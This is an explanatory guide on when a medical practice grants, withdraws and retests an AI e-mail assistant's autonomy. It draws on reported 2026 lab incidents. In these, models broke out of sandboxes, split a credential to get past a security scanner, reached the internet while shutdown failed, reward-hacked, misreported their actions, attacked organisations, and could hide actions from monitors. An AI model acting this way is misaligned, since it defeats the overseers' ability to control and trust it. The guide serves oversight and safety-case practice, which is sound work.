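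OpenAI similarly put smaller training runs before its largest one in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks on models it meant to release. It then did smaller runs to check its safeguards and kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence.

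### When to withdraw permission

The practice should also write the conditions for withdrawal before the trial starts:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A message reaches the wrong patient | Stop all unsupervised sending at once |
| Three confirmations of the wrong appointment in a month | Return to the previous limit |
| The harness and mail server logs disagree | Hold all messages until somebody explains why |
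| Nobody has checked the sent folder for a working day | Hold all messages until somebody does |
| The model, tools or guardrails change | Return to drafts until the practice has retested |

The manager can check whether "three in a month" is a sensible threshold. At 40 confirmations a day, the assistant sends about 800 a month. If its true error rate is 0.1%, three or more errors will occur in about 5% of months, so false alarms will be rare. If the rate has risen to 1%, three or more will occur in about 99% of months.

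The trigger works only if somebody notices the errors. If the receptionist reads one message in ten and no patients complain, she will see an average of 0.8 errors a month at the 1% rate, and the trigger will fire in only about 5% of months. When the practice moves from reading every message to reading a sample, it has to lower the threshold or take larger samples.

Anthropic was also slow to detect an incident from April. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar criticised the company for taking about three months to find it.

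An agent can keep running after monitoring catches a problem if the stop control fails. In September a model in training at OpenAI got past the company's internet restrictions. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown didn't work and the model ran for another two and a half hours. The practice should therefore rehearse withdrawing the assistant's autonomy every month. Someone should trigger a false alert, then check that the mail server refuses the assistant's next message and that queued messages stay unsent.

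When the practice withdraws permission, it also has to undo the wrong lessons the assistant has learned. After a model in training showed signs of reward hacking in February, Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the tasks that had encouraged it. The practice can do the equivalent by restoring an earlier memory snapshot and removing the ratings that taught the assistant the wrong lesson.

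Finally, someone has to take over the work when autonomy is withdrawn. If the practice has already cut the receptionist's hours by two a day, the manager will be reluctant to act on a trigger. It is safer to keep those hours available until the assistant has worked well for several months.

### What to retest after a change

A change to the system removes the support for any grade that depended on the old version. How much the practice must retest depends on what changed:

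- **Model, harness or system prompt:** all the tests, because any behaviour may be different.
- **Memory:** the fixed probes, with a new snapshot each month even if nobody alters the software.
- **Tools:** the tasks that use the tool, its error messages and the guardrails that check its calls.
- **Guardrails:** the wrong tool calls and the harmless ones, including new cases after a repair.

A newer model isn't necessarily safer. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and more often went ahead without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Both faults would matter a great deal in an assistant that sends e-mail. The practice should find out when its provider plans to retire the current version, so that it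 has time to test the replacement.

Guardrails also need regular checks when no one has deliberately changed anything. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had missed a gap in one of its classifiers for eleven months, and it revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks as a result. The practice can test its guardrail every week with a few known bad messages, which takes a minute and would expose a similar failure within days.

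### How OpenAI and Anthropic resumed work in 2026

Three decisions from 2026 show how AI companies handle the same problem on a larger scale.

The earliest case involved a model OpenAI had built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, it spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could submit code to a public GitHub project, although its instructions were to post the results only on Slack. In another task, it split a login credential in two to get it past a security scanner. OpenAI paused access, turned these failures into new tests, retrained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that examines a session as a whole and can pause it.

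OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, but it timed out before taking effect. OpenAI restored limited access, and on 20 July it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

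This is a sensible sequence, but the published evidence is thin. OpenAI doesn't say how many replays it ran or what share of actions were caught, and it mentions no outside check. It also acknowledges that the model might not attempt the same action in a replay, so a replay in which nothing is caught may mean only that the model behaved differently that time.

After its models attacked real organisations during security exercises, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Both had resumed by 31 August. Anthropic had added a live classifier to catch escape attempts and unexpected internet access, and outside partners had to commit to certain practices, including checking that every exercise has a solution.

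Anthropic restarted work in stages. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk training environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for a better classifier. In April the company had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged over 10% of them as faulty, and reinstated each faulty one only after it was repaired. Its reviewers still let some flawed environments through because they dismissed automatic warnings as false alarms. Anthropic made these checks itself, and METR's independent review was still only planned when evaluations resumed.

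OpenAI paused training in September after the model in training reached the internet. The company blocked internet access for training and had teams of agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed, and training resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research later published weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

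| Decision | What the company checked | Outside check | Developments by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restores access to the long-running model | Replays of earlier failures | None mentioned | No serious circumvention in the first weeks, according to OpenAI |
| Anthropic resumes cyber evaluations | Isolation, transcripts and a live classifier | METR review planned | Anthropic published its own assessment of the incidents, and METR agreed to investigate |
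| OpenAI resumes frontier training | Attacks on the sandbox by its own agents | METR and Redwood found flaws but did not verify the repairs | OpenAI agreed to four outside assessments |

In each case, the company that wanted to resume also judged whether it was ready. None of the three announcements gave a numerical threshold that the company had set beforehand, so outsiders can't tell whether the evidence met an existing standard or the company chose the standard after seeing the evidence.

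OpenAI concludes from the July case that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a company should also limit deployment and be ready to pull back. David Robinson, who helped write OpenAI's framework for severe risks and has since left, disagrees. He argues that releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear is no longer enough for models this powerful, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. He wants laboratories to plan with the care used at nuclear power stations.

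Which side is right depends on whether the first failure is tolerable. The practice can tolerate a wrong appointment time and learn from it, but an attack on another company's servers is not tolerable, so the developer has to find the fault before the model can reach those servers. Limited deployment is a good method only if the limits hold even when the agent behaves badly.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries and examines how it should apply to advanced AI. The manager's written claim, her table of grades and the doctor's objection would together make a small safety case.

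On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as a goal, and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

The fullest description of the guidelines comes from 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language report. The documentation covers training methods, containment and monitoring. Then:

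1. A different team member writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the argument, and the training team responds.
2. Senior leaders review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
3. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
4. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the argument, a prepared plan pauses every affected run.
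5. After a serious incident, the company investigates the cause and publishes its findings.

The fourth step is especially useful because it makes permission depend on the argument that justified it. If the practice learns that its calendar sometimes returns cancelled appointments, it should stop letting the assistant send messages on its own, even if no wrong message has gone out yet, because the case for allowing this no longer holds.

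The guidelines have two clear gaps. They cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. Everyone with a veto also works for OpenAI, so they may all feel the same pressure to continue training. OpenAI published the guidelines three days before training resumed, while it was still putting them into practice.

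By 18 November, OpenAI had said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases. It also described three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. As access widens, it relies increasingly on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the product.

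*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary from 1 December, describes a further proposal in which developers would agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards work before passing each one. Shared rules would reduce the fear of losing ground to a less careful rival. But the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass the check, and both need to be set before there are results to judge.

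### What an EU regulatory sandbox proves

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, in which a company develops or tests an AI system for a limited time under a public authority's supervision. The Act as adopted in 2024 required these sandboxes to be operating by 2 August 2026, but applicants should check whether later amendments have changed that date. The authority can provide a written record of the activities and an exit report, which the company may use to show that its system complies with the Act. Participants who follow the authority's guidance in good faith are protected from fines under the Act but remain liable for harm to others. Taking part shows that a company worked under supervision and documented what it did, but it doesn't show that the system is safe, and Singh and colleagues warn against treating it as technical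 validation or certification. If the practice's supplier had taken part in a sandbox, the manager could ask to see the exit report, but she would still have to test whether the assistant confuses two patients with the same surname.

### Whether to bring in outside evaluators

The main argument for outside evaluators is that a developer has reasons to accept its own evidence. Outsiders may also find problems that insiders missed, as METR and Redwood did with the flaw in OpenAI's monitoring. But their usefulness depends on when they start and what they can see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late, because a model can do harm during internal use. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, which an outsider with access only to the model can't inspect.

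In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. In November the company announced agreements with four organisations:

| Organisation | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
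| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up intended |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

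Critics consider this far less than Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the projects but notes that the evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the team members and choose which staff they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism.

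Outside review has drawbacks. Giving each additional evaluator access to unreleased models and source code increases the risk of leaks, and researchers have to spend time explaining their work. Evaluators who depend on a company for access, or hope for a longer contract, may also soften their conclusions. A narrow review can do harm if people take it as approval of the whole system. Under the weakest-link rule, it can raise the grade only for the part that the reviewers examined. A favourable report on OpenAI's alignment tests, for example, would not show whether the company's shutdown control works.

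For a company whose failures can harm strangers, these drawbacks are worth accepting. The evaluators should choose their own samples, see the raw records, check repairs as well as faults, and be free to publish their disagreements. The company can reasonably protect trade secrets and security details, as long as the evaluators can say what they could not check.

The practice needs much less. A manager from another practice could spend an afternoon with the logs from the copied office, choose 50 runs herself, and score them without seeing the original scores. She could then watch someone trigger the stop control. The sandbox contains only fictitious patients, so she can see all its records without breaching confidentiality. The supervised trial is harder to review because its messages are real. The practice would have to remove names and medical details or bring in someone who already has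 a legal duty of confidentiality. It makes sense to arrange the sandbox review before the assistant sends its first real confirmation, and another review before it gets a general send tool.
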